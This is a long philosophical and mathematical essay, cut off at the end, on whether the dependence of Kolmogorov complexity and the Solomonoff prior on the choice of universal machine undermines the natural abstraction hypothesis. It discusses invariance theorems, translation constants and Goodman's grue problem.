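# Does the Choice of Universal Machine Undermine Claims of Convergent Natural Abstractions?

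## Shortest programs, reference machines and natural abstractions

Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple a piece of data is. For a string of 0s and 1s, it is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently between 1964 and 1966. It gives one exact reading of Occam's razor, under which we should prefer the model with the shortest program among those that fit the data.

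The natural abstraction hypothesis is much younger and comes from research on AI alignment, which is about getting AI systems to do what people intend. It holds that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will converge on the same high-level concepts. If that is true, a machine or an alien that dealt with trees and hot gases would also end up with the concepts "tree" and "temperature".

A program's length depends on the programming language, so two minds that measure length in different languages may settle on different models of the same world. If concepts are parts of models, the two minds might not share concepts either.

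### Programs and the machines that run them

A Turing machine, the model of computation that Alan Turing described in 1936, has a tape of cells, a head that reads or writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each machine does one job. But, as Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains, one can write any machine's rules down as a string, put all such strings in order, and so number the machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and onwards. A universal Turing machine U takes a machine's number i together with an input x, and does whatever that machine would have done:

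U(⟨i, x⟩) = Tᵢ(x), for every i and every x.

U is in effect a programming language. There are infinitely many universal machines. Python, C and Lisp are universal in the same sense, and so are Conway's Game of Life and Minecraft. They can all compute the same functions, but a given function may need a longer program on one machine than on another. The reference machine is the one we use to measure program lengths.

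Take the string x = 0101010101010101, which is eight copies of "01". One program for it contains all sixteen bits and an instruction to print them. Another amounts to "print 01 eight times". With sixteen bits there isn't much to save, but in Bédard's version of the example the pair repeats a million times, and there the loop wins by an enormous margin, because only the count inside it has to grow. The Kolmogorov complexity of x on machine U is the length of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

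K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Textbooks often drop the subscript U. For the question of convergence it has to stay.

The machine must be able to determine where a program ends from the program itself, without a blank space or end marker after it. So no valid program can be the beginning of another, and a set of strings with this property is called "prefix-free". For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free set, but 0, 01 and 011 don't, because after reading a 0 the machine can't determine whether to stop.

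The prefix-free condition lets program lengths behave like probabilities. If each program has a weight of 2^(−length), the weights of any prefix-free set add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). For the four strings above, they add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Some Turing machine ignores its input and always prints x. Without the condition, that machine's number followed by any string would count as a program for x, and the total weight of those programs would be infinite.

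### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff's proposal was to imagine a universal machine that runs a program chosen by coin flips. The chance that x comes out is the total weight of all the programs that print x:

P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every p with U(p) = x.

Here is a worked example with invented lengths. Suppose that only three programs on machine U print the sixteen-bit string:

- *Repeat*: print 01 eight times. 11 bits.
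- *Flip*: start with 0, then write the current bit and reverse it, sixteen times over. 14 bits.
- *Copy*: print the following sixteen bits. 22 bits.

Then K_U(x) is 11, and P_U(x) is 2^(−11) + 2^(−14) + 2^(−22), or about 0.00055. The shortest program contributes roughly 89% of that. By the coding theorem, P_U(x) never exceeds 2^(−K_U(x)) by more than a fixed factor, which is the same for every string. A string's weight is therefore roughly 2^(−K_U(x)), and each extra bit in its shortest program roughly halves that weight.

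A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data. The Solomonoff prior covers all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs on the chosen machine. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the underlying idea with a mixture predictor, which averages the forecasts of a pool of hypotheses and, as data comes in, shifts weight towards those that forecast well. He doubts advocates' claims that the result is a universal method of prediction, or even a solution to the philosophical problem of induction. A basic lesson of machine learning is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well, and that a bias that helps in some circumstances will hurt in others.

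The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of reference machine, which is one obvious place for such a bias to get in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists this dependence as the first of two well-known problems for the approach. The second is that nobody can compute the prior exactly, so real minds can at best approximate it.

A second invented machine, V, illustrates the first problem. It has a short basic instruction for reversing a bit, but loops over stored text need longer code. On V, *Flip* takes 10 bits, *Repeat* takes 15 and *Copy* still takes 22. *Repeat* had eight times the weight of *Flip* on U, but on V *Flip* has thirty-two times the weight of *Repeat*. The invariance theorem limits the gap between K_U and K_V to a constant that does not depend on the string, but here the shortest program changes from *Repeat* to *Flip* even though the two complexities differ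 by only one bit.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) and split it into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold all the information that is relevant far away from it.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
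- *Convergence*: minds built in many different ways come to rely on roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth's example is a box of balls that bounce around without losing energy. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed. Everything else about the starting state soon becomes useless for prediction, because chaos magnifies any uncertainty about the balls' initial positions and speeds. So someone who wants to know how the box will affect its surroundings needs only a few numbers. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, works for the same reason.

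Trees are a less clear case. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth imagines that the earth is gone and only one tree is left. Much of that tree's DNA sequence would then carry no information about anything elsewhere, so it would not be a natural abstraction. But while many genetically similar trees exist, the typical sequence does carry information about distant things and can count as one.

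Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical and the third as a more mathematical claim that should lead to theorems. The choice of reference machine bears mainly on the third. A box of gas conserves the same quantities whatever language is used to describe it, so abstractability looks safe. It is less clear that every mind will pick out those quantities and build its model around them.

The hypothesis also doesn't require all minds to have the same concepts. A prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island may never need a concept of snow. Wentworth claims that natural abstractions form an approximately discrete set, with gaps between them, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have extremely close but different concepts of it. A commenter on the same post distinguished the "useful abstraction hypothesis", that low-dimensional summaries work well for prediction, from the stronger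 "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is one natural set of these summaries and both people and AI systems will use it. The commenter accepted the first and doubted the second, citing rival schools within a single science. Machine dependence is a problem only for the second, since many different languages could each yield summaries that work.

Wentworth is interested in natural abstractions mainly because of alignment. People value things like trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone has preferences about quantum fields as such. If an AI system had the same high-level concepts as its makers, they could hope to find those concepts inside it and state goals in terms of them. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he also asks how babies can learn what "apple" means from an example or two. He puts the number of possible ways to sort one-megabyte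 images into apples and non-apples at two to the power of two to the power of a million. Learning the right one by brute force would take about two to the million examples. Babies must therefore start with a strong sense of which groupings are likely to have a word, and natural abstractions would explain where they get it.

I think the puzzle does establish that babies have a strong inductive bias.

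 It does not establish that a mind of a different make would have the same one.

### Where simplicity and concepts meet

Suppose that minds look for the simplest model of their data, and that their concepts are parts of that model. Which model is simplest depends on the reference machine, so changing the machine may change the concepts.

For example, the best program for the sixteen-bit string on machine U contains a unit, "01", and a count, eight. On machine V, it contains a current bit and an operation that reverses it. Someone inspecting the two programs would find a notion of a pair only in the first, and a notion of alternation in the second.

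In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Wentworth and David Lorell complain that theorists of Kolmogorov complexity usually treat programs as black boxes. In their story, a customer and a bartender are both ideal reasoners of Solomonoff's kind. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the bartender brings a drink that matches what the customer expected. If the bartender had sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer might have asked for something blue and received something pink of the same strength. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which a short program can compute either reasoner's summary of a category from the other's. But they assume that both reasoners use the same Turing machine, so the problem of machine dependence doesn't arise.

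### Predictions, models and concepts

"Convergence" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Two minds converge on a predictive distribution if they give the same probabilities to the same observations, but their models may still differ internally. For example, *Repeat* and *Flip*, altered to run forever, make the same prediction for every future bit. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth mentions a more extreme case, a system that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out. Such a system could behave optimally even though its internals look like pure noise.

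Convergence of whole models is a much stronger condition, because the two minds would have to run the same program, or at least programs with the same structure throughout, and *Repeat* and *Flip* do not meet it.

Convergence of concepts lies somewhere in between, and it is what the natural abstraction hypothesis is about. The usual way to make it precise is with latent variables. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity inside a model that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain the observations, like the unknown bias of a die behind a long series of rolls. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who agree on the predictive distribution,

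P[X = x | M_A] = P[X = x | M_B], for every x,

where X stands for the observations and M_A and M_B are their two models. Alice and Bob may still explain X with entirely different latents. Wentworth and Lorell connect this to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the point that models with identical testable predictions can have radically different insides. They then ask when Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

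For example, the observations could be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, and Alice's latent could be the temperature. If the gas is ideal and Bob uses the average energy per molecule, he has the same concept as Alice, since each quantity determines the other. Bob could instead use the complete state of the first chunk as his latent. He would predict just as well, and Alice's temperature would still be a function of his latent, but nobody could recover his latent from hers, so translation would work in only one direction.

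Two minds can also share a concept but make different predictions. For example, two forecasters can both understand temperature and disagree about tomorrow's. So agreement in predictions is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement in concepts. This matters for the practical hopes behind the hypothesis, because an AI system could match human predictions about forests perfectly and still contain nothing that an engineer could identify as its concept of a tree.

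There are four main answers to the question of whether machine dependence undermines convergence:

1. The dependence defeats convergence, because minds with different reference machines will have different simplest models, and where minds do share concepts this is due to similarities between the minds themselves, as Alfred Harwood argues about abstractions in general in *Abstractions are not Natural*.
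2. Shared data removes the dependence, because the difference between two machines is a fixed cost while the evidence keeps growing, and different Solomonoff priors converge as the data accumulates.
3. The convergence theorems do not rest on simplicity in the first place, since Wentworth and Lorell derive translatability in *Natural Latents* from conditions on how a latent relates to the observations, and program length appears nowhere among them.
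4. Convergence holds only with an added assumption about realistic priors, namely that the minds in question have inductive biases similar enough to rule out the strange reference machines on which it would fail.

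## How far a change of machine can reorder the simplest models

In the sixteen-bit string example, *Repeat* was the shortest program on one machine and *Flip* on the other. But I invented those program lengths, so the example can't show how much two machines may differ. The invariance theorem limits the difference, but it can still be large.

From here on, U and V stand for any two reference machines. To compare models, we can write each one as a string, for instance as equations in a fixed notation. K_U(A) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print model A.

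### The invariance theorem

For any two reference machines U and V, there is a constant a such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a, for every string x.

This is the translation constant, the number of bits U needs to simulate V.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, give a short proof, which also works for prefix-free machines. Number all the prefix-free machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and onwards. Then build U so that, when it reads e zeros, a 1 and a program p, it does whatever machine number e would do with p:

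U(0^e 1 p) = T_e(p).

V has some number e in this list. Let p be the shortest program for x on V, so |p| = K_V(x). Then the program 0^e 1 p makes U print x, and it is e + 1 bits longer than p. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + e + 1, which proves the theorem with a = e + 1. Any other machine that can run V's programs after a fixed prefix satisfies the same inequality, with the length of its own prefix in place of e + 1.

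If V can simulate U in the same way, at a cost of b bits, the inequality also holds in the other direction. Together they give

−b ≤ K_U(x) − K_V(x) ≤ a, for every x.

The prefix is in effect an interpreter, a program that lets one language run programs written in another. Solomonoff called it the "translation instructions". The online notebook entry *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) writes the constant as K_U(V), the complexity of machine V relative to U.

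Writing a machine's number as a row of zeros is wasteful, since machine number one million would take 1,000,001 bits. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff also describe a better code, which writes the number in binary, puts a 0 in front of each digit and marks the end with a 1, so the same machine needs only 41 bits. The size of a translation constant therefore depends a good deal on the design of the prefix, and any particular figure is usually only an upper bound.

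The theorem doesn't cover every universal machine. Bédard describes one that accepts another machine's program only as a row of 1s, whose length is the program's position in a list of all strings. A twenty-bit program would become a row of more than a million 1s, and the penalty grows with the program, so no constant can cover it. A machine is called "optimal" if its complexities satisfy the theorem's inequality against every other machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) proves that for each optimal machine, some machine that works by fixed prefixes gives every string exactly the same complexity. So we lose nothing by considering only machines that work by fixed prefixes. But we have to assume that minds measure simplicity on optimal machines. If a mind didn't, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that its complexities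 stay within a constant of those on an optimal machine.

Many results about Kolmogorov complexity still hold after a change of machine because they already allow for an error of a few bits. For example, the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus a term that grows with the logarithm of their length, and this term can absorb any constant added by the change. The statement "A is simpler than B" allows for no such error. Bauwens and colleagues remark that it would have an objective, though somewhat arbitrary, meaning if everyone agreed on one programming language.

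### Building a machine to order

Here is a worked example with invented lengths. Three models fit a long record of a planet's positions equally well:

- *Ellipse*: the planet moves on an ellipse around the sun.
- *Epicycle*: the planet moves on a small circle whose centre moves on a larger one.
- *Table*: the planet runs through a stored list of positions and then starts again.

On machine U, their shortest programs take 100, 120 and 150 bits. Suppose that someone wants the opposite order. They can build a machine V with two kinds of program. If the first bit is 1, V reads a short codeword and prints the model that the codeword stands for. If V reads k zeros, it runs U on whatever follows. With k = 4, the lengths are:

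| Model | Shortest program on U | Codeword on V | Length on V by way of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ellipse* | 100 bits | 1110 (4 bits) | 104 bits |
| *Epicycle* | 120 bits | 110 (3 bits) | 124 bits |
| *Table* | 150 bits | 10 (2 bits) | 154 bits |

V is a legitimate reference machine because it is both prefix-free and universal. It is prefix-free because no codeword begins another codeword, no U program begins another U program, and the two kinds of program differ in their first bit on V. It is universal because it runs any U program when four zeros are put in front of it.

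If we count only the shortest programs, the Solomonoff prior on U gives *Ellipse* 2^20 times the weight of *Epicycle* (about a million) and 2^50 times the weight of *Table* (about 10^15). On V, *Table* has twice the weight of *Epicycle* and four times the weight of *Ellipse*. Longer codewords would make the odds on V more lopsided. If the codewords for *Table*, *Epicycle* and *Ellipse* had 2, 32 and 52 bits, the odds on V would be the exact reverse of those on U.

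Assigning the codewords differently can produce any of the six possible orders, and the same method works for any finite list. It can fail only if a listed model already has a very short program on U. If *Ellipse* had a one-bit program on U and k were 1, V could print it in two bits, and it would tie with *Table*. This can't happen if k is at least the length of the longest codeword.

Models not on the list keep their order among themselves, since each becomes four bits longer. But *Table* now comes ahead of nearly all of them, including many that were far simpler on U.

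Delahaye and Zenil (2008) state in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that, for any two strings, if one is simpler on some universal machine, it is possible to construct another machine that reverses the order. They describe the complexity of a long program as "buried" inside the new machine. They regard such machines as artificial and would like to rule them out by finding languages that count as natural.

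V looks like a cheat because its designer had to know the three models beforehand. A less blatant method is to favour operations instead of finished models. Bauwens and colleagues build a machine that reserves a separate ten-bit prefix for each of, say, a hundred computable functions. The output of any of these functions is then at most ten bits more complex than its input. This seems closer to how two minds might differ, since one might have a quick way to reverse a sequence or rotate a shape, while the other might have to assemble the operation from smaller steps.

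The second mind's program can define the operation once, at the start, and then call it as often as needed, so its handicap doesn't have to grow each time a model uses the operation. The handicap is at most the length of an interpreter, however long the model is.

### When the order cannot change

The two translation constants together put a limit on reordering. Suppose that model A is g bits simpler than model B on U, and that B is simpler than A on V. As before, U needs a bits to simulate V, and V needs b bits to simulate U. Then

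K_U(B) ≤ K_V(B) + a < K_V(A) + a ≤ K_U(A) + b + a,

and therefore g = K_U(B) − K_U(A) < a + b.

So the order can flip only if the two constants add up to more than the gap. If they add up to 400 bits, a model that is 500 bits simpler than another on U is also simpler on V.

In the planet example, *Ellipse* is 50 bits simpler than *Table* on U, and V needs 4 bits to simulate U. By the flip condition, U must need more than 46 bits to simulate V. It needs at least 148, because *Table* takes 150 bits on U and only 2 on V. V's designer has moved most of the description of *Table* into the machine, so a program that simulates V on U has to include that description.

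Relative to U, V is a complicated machine with a planetary table built in, yet simulating U on V takes only four bits. The designer could just as well have chosen k = 1,000, and simulating U on V would then take 1,000 bits. We can't tell from a long translation program alone which of two machines is the odd one, so singling out a privileged machine requires some further standard.

The flip condition is necessary for a reordering but not sufficient. Two languages might have a large translation constant because they handle text in very different ways, and still rank all models of the planets in the same order. The constants bound the worst case over all strings, and that case may be unrelated to the models that two minds are comparing.

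Kraft's inequality gives a different kind of limit. Bédard proves it by letting each program stand for the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. The program 10, for example, covers the numbers from 1/2 up to 3/4. A program of n bits covers an interval of length 2^(−n). In a prefix-free set, no program is the beginning of another, so the intervals don't overlap and their lengths add up to at most 1.

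A program of ten bits or fewer takes up at least 1/1,024 of the line, so no machine can have more than 1,024 models with programs that short. On V, the three codewords take up 7/16 of the line, and everything U can do fits into another 1/16.

Most longer strings also lack short programs. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, but fewer than 2^80 programs shorter than 80 bits. So on any machine, fewer than one in a million of those strings have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

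So a change of machine can't make all strange models simple. It can make some models simpler only by making others more complex. But Bédard also proves the converse of Kraft's inequality, that any list of lengths whose weights add up to at most 1 belongs to some prefix-free set. The designer of a machine can therefore divide the total weight among models in any way. This limit helps the natural abstraction hypothesis only modestly, because two minds could each have very few simple models and still have different ones.

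### Which comes first, the machines or the string?

The phrase "up to a constant" is easy to misread because, as Sterkenburg points out, how much it guarantees depends on the order in which one makes the choices.

If we first fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, the choice between them matters less and less per symbol, because the difference between a string's two complexities stays below a constant. If the larger translation constant is 1,000 bits, the machines can differ by up to one bit per symbol on a string of 1,000 symbols, but by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol on a string of a million.

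If we fix the string first and choose the machines afterwards, the difference in the string's complexity between two machines "can be literally anything", in Sterkenburg's words. One machine can print the string when it reads the single bit 1. Another can require a thousand zeros before every program, which puts the same string's complexity above 1,000 bits. Requiring a billion zeros would put it above a billion bits.

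The same holds for the Solomonoff prior. For a given string, we can choose two machines that make the ratio between its probabilities as large as we like. But if we fix the machines first, the t-th roots of the probabilities they assign to a string of length t converge as t grows. For example, if the ratio never exceeds 2^1,000, then after a million symbols its millionth root is at most about 1.0007. Sterkenburg adds that even this convergence does not guarantee that the machines' predictions converge on every sequence.

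The natural abstraction hypothesis is about a wide variety of minds in the same environment. It fixes the environment first and then lets the minds vary, so the bad order seems to be the relevant one for the question about concepts. Someone who defends convergence can reply that only certain minds are at issue, but then the argument depends on which minds those are, and the invariance theorem does not help determine that.

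Averaging over symbols is also a problem in itself, because a string of data can grow without limit while *Ellipse* and *Epicycle* stay the same size. Their gap is still 20 bits after a million observations. Data can outweigh such a gap when two models make different predictions, but these two fit the record equally well.

### A yes-or-no question that depends on the machine

Even a small, bounded difference between two machines can change a qualitative fact. In a trivial example from Bauwens and colleagues, some universal machines give every string an even complexity, and others give every string an odd one.

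A result from February 2026 is much less trivial. It concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No ordinary program can solve this problem in general, but one might be able to with the help of a black box that immediately answers whether any given string is random. A string is random on a given machine if no program shorter than the string prints it. The question is whether a program with this box could solve the halting problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

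Earlier work had found a universal machine for which the answer is yes. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, constructs one for which the answer is no and so resolves a problem posed by Eric Allender. The new machine has the same two-part design as V. After d zeros it runs an ordinary universal machine, and after a 1 it runs a function designed to make every fast program fail. No string is more than d bits more complex on the new machine than on the ordinary one.

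The time limit is essential because, without it, a slow enough program can use the box to solve the halting problem, whichever universal machine we choose. This works because, for every universal machine, a computable procedure turns a program into a list of strings, at least one of which is random if and only if the program halts. Milovanov credits this older result to Kummer.

I think this should make us suspicious of the common argument that two machines must agree on everything important because they differ only by a constant. Milovanov's result shows that this argument is invalid. Whether two minds share a concept is also a yes-or-no question, but the result doesn't show that they would disagree about concepts, since it concerns the set of all random strings and a strict limit on running time.

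### How large the constants are in practice

So far, the constants could have been any size. For languages that people have actually designed, there are some estimates.

In 1965, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick one machine without being arbitrary, but he expected the complexities given by "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be well defined for practical purposes.

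Kolmogorov's remark is plausible for *War and Peace*, whose text takes millions of bits even after good compression, so a few hundred bits hardly change the total. But a ranking depends on the difference between two totals, and two very large models can differ by only ten bits. The remark therefore supports the stability of complexity values for large objects, but not the stability of the order of models with nearly equal complexity.

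Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, wrote in 1977 that where complexity appears in an exponent, as it often does, an acceptable constant can be only tens of bits. The Solomonoff prior, for example, gives a string a weight of roughly 2^(−K), so if two machines differ by 300 bits on some model, the model's weight can change by a factor of about 10^90. Levin proposed a concrete machine and thought its constants relative to other natural choices would probably not exceed a few hundred bits, and might be only several tens in one version. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have ever used the machine.

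Bauwens and colleagues illustrate the problem by testing whether a coin is fair. They treat a record of n tosses with complexity n − d as evidence against a fair coin, with an effective p-value of 2^(−d). If d is 40, the p-value is less than one in a trillion, and nearly anyone would conclude that the coin was unfair. But on a machine that assigns the same record 40 more bits of complexity, d is zero and the record is no longer evidence against a fair coin. They see no practical hope of using any specific complexity function as a standard for statistical proof in court.

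Their own rough estimate of the constants is much higher than Kolmogorov's. When computers had 32 kilobytes of memory, an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes. This suggests constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, the range Kolmogorov hoped to avoid.

Languages designed to be tiny do much better. John Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* presents a language of that name, invented in 2004 to give Kolmogorov complexity a simple, concrete definition. Its universal machine, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits (29 bytes), and a self-interpreter can be as short as 170 bits. A program for the sequence that marks which numbers are prime takes 167 bits.

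The length of a self-interpreter shows how compactly a language can express an interpreter, but it is not a translation constant between two different languages, since any machine can run its own programs with no extra bits. For translation between languages, Tromp uses a byte-based version of the lambda language to write an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight commands. Tromp leaves the reverse interpreter as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers", so only one of the two constants has a known bound.

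Suppose the reverse interpreter also took 829 bits. The flip condition would then guarantee that two models keep their order only if their lengths differ by at least 1,658 bits, which is at least nine times the length of the program for the primes. Two models that each take a few hundred bits differ by much less than that, so the theorem rules out no reordering of compact models, even between two of the smallest languages anyone has made.

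Nobody has written an interpreter for brains or neural networks, so their constants have not been measured. They are not minimal languages, so I expect the constants to be closer to the Pascal range than to Tromp's, and perhaps far above the Pascal range.

Even large translation constants cannot reverse some comparisons. A version of *Table* that stores a million separate positions at 20 bits each, without compression, takes about 20 million bits. If a short law could produce the same positions, two translation constants of 100,000 bits each would be far too small to make up the difference, and minds with such machines would agree that the law is simpler than the table. But they could still disagree about whether the law should use an ellipse or epicycles, because both versions are short.

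## The case that machine dependence defeats convergence

If a change of machine can swap two short laws, then minds with different machines may describe the same planets in different terms. A sceptic about natural abstractions can turn this into a general argument:

1. Minds differ in what they can express cheaply.
2. That difference acts as a difference of reference machine.
3. The simplest model of a fixed body of data varies with the reference machine.
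4. A mind's concepts are parts of its simplest model.
5. So concepts vary from mind to mind, even among minds that have the same data.

The main replies challenge different premises. People who think realistic minds have very similar biases deny that those minds differ much in what they can describe briefly (premise 1). People who believe in one privileged machine accept that minds differ in this way, but deny that each mind's habits set a proper standard of simplicity (premise 2). Those who argue from shared data accept premise 3 for fixed data, but object that real data keep growing. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems don't rely on premise 4, because their conditions on a latent don't mention program length.

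The conclusion also doesn't strictly follow from the premises, since two different models can share some parts. *Ellipse* and *Epicycle* give the orbit different shapes, but both represent the planet as a single body with a position at each moment. So the sceptic still has to show that changing the machine changes the parts of a model that matter as concepts.

Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* gives a separate reason to doubt convergence, which is that minds differ in their senses and goals. The argument above doesn't depend on such differences, since all the minds in it have the same data and want only the simplest model of it.

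### Choosing a machine is choosing a prior

The most general support for premise 3 comes from a theorem about the Solomonoff prior. Imagine a list of all computable hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and onwards, each of which assigns a probability to every string of observations. Give every hypothesis a positive weight wᵢ, make sure that the weights add up to at most 1, and take the weighted average:

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

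Programs and their lengths don't appear in this formula. But Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that these mixtures and the Solomonoff priors are exactly the same set, ignoring the empty string. Earlier work had shown only that they agree up to constant factors. The hypotheses and weights don't have to be fully computable, as long as a program can approximate them from below.

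One half of the proof starts from a machine U, on which each program consists of a prefix that picks out some machine Tᵢ, followed by an input for Tᵢ. If we choose the program's bits by coin flips, we get a given n-bit prefix with probability 2^(−n). The Solomonoff prior on U is therefore a mixture in which the length of each hypothesis's prefix determines its weight.

The other half is to start from the weights and build a machine that matches them. Suppose someone wants to give *Epicycle* a weight of 5/8, *Ellipse* 1/4, and all other hypotheses a combined 1/8. Since 5/8 is 1/2 + 1/8, *Epicycle* gets two codewords, 0 and 100. *Ellipse* gets 11, and all other hypotheses get codewords that begin with 101. Coin flips will then select *Epicycle* with probability 5/8. Wood and colleagues use the same method for infinitely many hypotheses at once.

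Sterkenburg presents this as part of a representation theorem, under which choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing computable weights. Description lengths generally correspond to probabilities, so a hypothesis is "simple" only relative to a way of measuring length, just as an event is "probable" only relative to a distribution. On this view, "the simplest model" means the model that the chosen prior favours.

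The theorem holds even if the coin is biased. If it lands on 1 nine times out of ten, the three-bit program 111 is about seven times as probable as the one-bit program 0. Shorter programs are then not always more probable, but biased and fair coins still generate the same set of priors.

Machine dependence is a serious problem for the argument that minds will converge because they all prefer simplicity. If each mind can measure simplicity with its own machine, the shared preference amounts to little more than each mind having a prior.

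Averaging over machines doesn't remove the dependence either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, puts a prior over all universal machines and mixes their Solomonoff priors. The result is again the Solomonoff prior of some single machine, so averaging only replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights on machines.

However, the theorem is about a hypothesis's total weight, and the hypothesis with the most weight may not have the shortest program. For example, a designer could split a weight of 1/2 into 1,024 codewords of 11 bits each. A rival with a single two-bit codeword would then have a shorter program but only half the weight. The sceptic can use either measure, but should use the same one throughout the argument. Every weight must also be positive, so no machine can rule out a computable hypothesis completely.

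### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives the standard example. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But "all emeralds are green" implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that they will be blue.

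The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but this doesn't show that the word is artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words the speaker starts with. Goodman showed this by defining "bleen" as the reverse of "grue", blue before t and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", since it means grue before t and bleen afterwards. The two pairs of definitions have the same form, so form alone can't show which pair of words is artificial.

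The grue problem can be restated in terms of machines. Suppose we record emeralds in the order in which people first examine them, with 0 for green and 1 for blue. Machine G runs like U but reverses every output bit after the t-th. Suppose, with lengths invented for illustration, that "print 0 forever" is a 12-bit program on U. The same program makes G print t zeros followed by endless ones, which is the grue sequence. If the grue sequence takes 60 bits on U, the green sequence takes 60 bits on G. After t green emeralds, a mind that uses U expects another green one, while a mind that uses G expects a blue one. U can also be built from G by reversing every output bit after the t-th, even though G may look like the tampered version.

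Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because it is better "entrenched", meaning that people have used it in many more past generalisations. This may explain why people agree with one another, but it makes the right concepts depend on a community's past language. A community with a different history could have entrenched "grue" instead, so a sceptic about natural abstractions could accept Goodman's solution.

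Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, uses the symmetry against Goodman. Physicists often meet pairs of descriptions that translate into each other perfectly, and they usually treat them as two notations for the same facts. For example, adding a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere doesn't change how any planet moves, because only differences in potential affect motion. Science rewritten entirely in terms of grue and bleen could likewise be our own science in another notation. In ordinary cases the rewriting isn't complete, so some facts distinguish green from grue, and a theory of induction can use them.

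Norton's point weakens the inference from different languages to different concepts, since two minds may have different basic terms and still describe the same things, as with miles and kilometres. But the minds on U and G differ in more than notation, because they read the same bits and disagree about the next one.

### A person as the reference machine

G is obviously contrived, so a thought experiment from online discussions of Solomonoff induction may be more persuasive. The reference machine is a person in an empty room, with an endless notebook for a tape. Programs are instructions in English, and the output is an encoding of what someone sees and hears. The machine is universal because the person can follow the instruction "run this Python program".

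On a universal machine with everyday human concepts built in, "the woman at the end of the street did it, and she is a witch" is a very short hypothesis. A Python programmer would first have to define a woman, a street and witchcraft. The equations of electromagnetism are short in mathematical notation but take a long time to explain to someone who knows no physics.

The example makes premises 1 and 2 look plausible. Human minds do already have some notions, which make some hypotheses shorter to describe. *LT²C²* (2013), which proposes a "language of thought" with a computable measure of complexity, also treats the choice of machine as a fundamental problem for short sequences.

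Premise 2 is easy to satisfy. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method of prediction counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of universal machine and finite limits. Any mind's habits of prediction will therefore correspond to some machine. But the machines of two actual minds could still be close together, and the sceptic needs them to be fairly far apart.

The witch hypothesis is also less of a threat than it seems, because a model has to reproduce the data, and "the witch did it" doesn't specify what she did. To account for a video of a walk through a building, the program would still have to describe the walls, the doors and the route. Invoking a witch doesn't shorten that description, so a hypothesis with a short name can still need a very long program.

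A second difficulty is that an adult's brain is not a pure prior. The person in the room learned about women and streets from experience, so part of what makes the hypothesis simple for them is old data. If we use the brain as a prior and then update on the same experiences, we count them twice. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes two people, Fred and Scott, who walk past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. Scott already knows that the next house is number 5, so he takes the idea that the numbers follow the primes more seriously than Fred does, though they may have the same standard of simplicity. Some of the differences in what minds find simple could likewise come from different data, and minds with the same data would not have those differences.

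### The same output from different parts

A second objection to convergence doesn't require the machines to rank predictions differently. Two programs can produce identical output and have about the same length but be organised differently inside.

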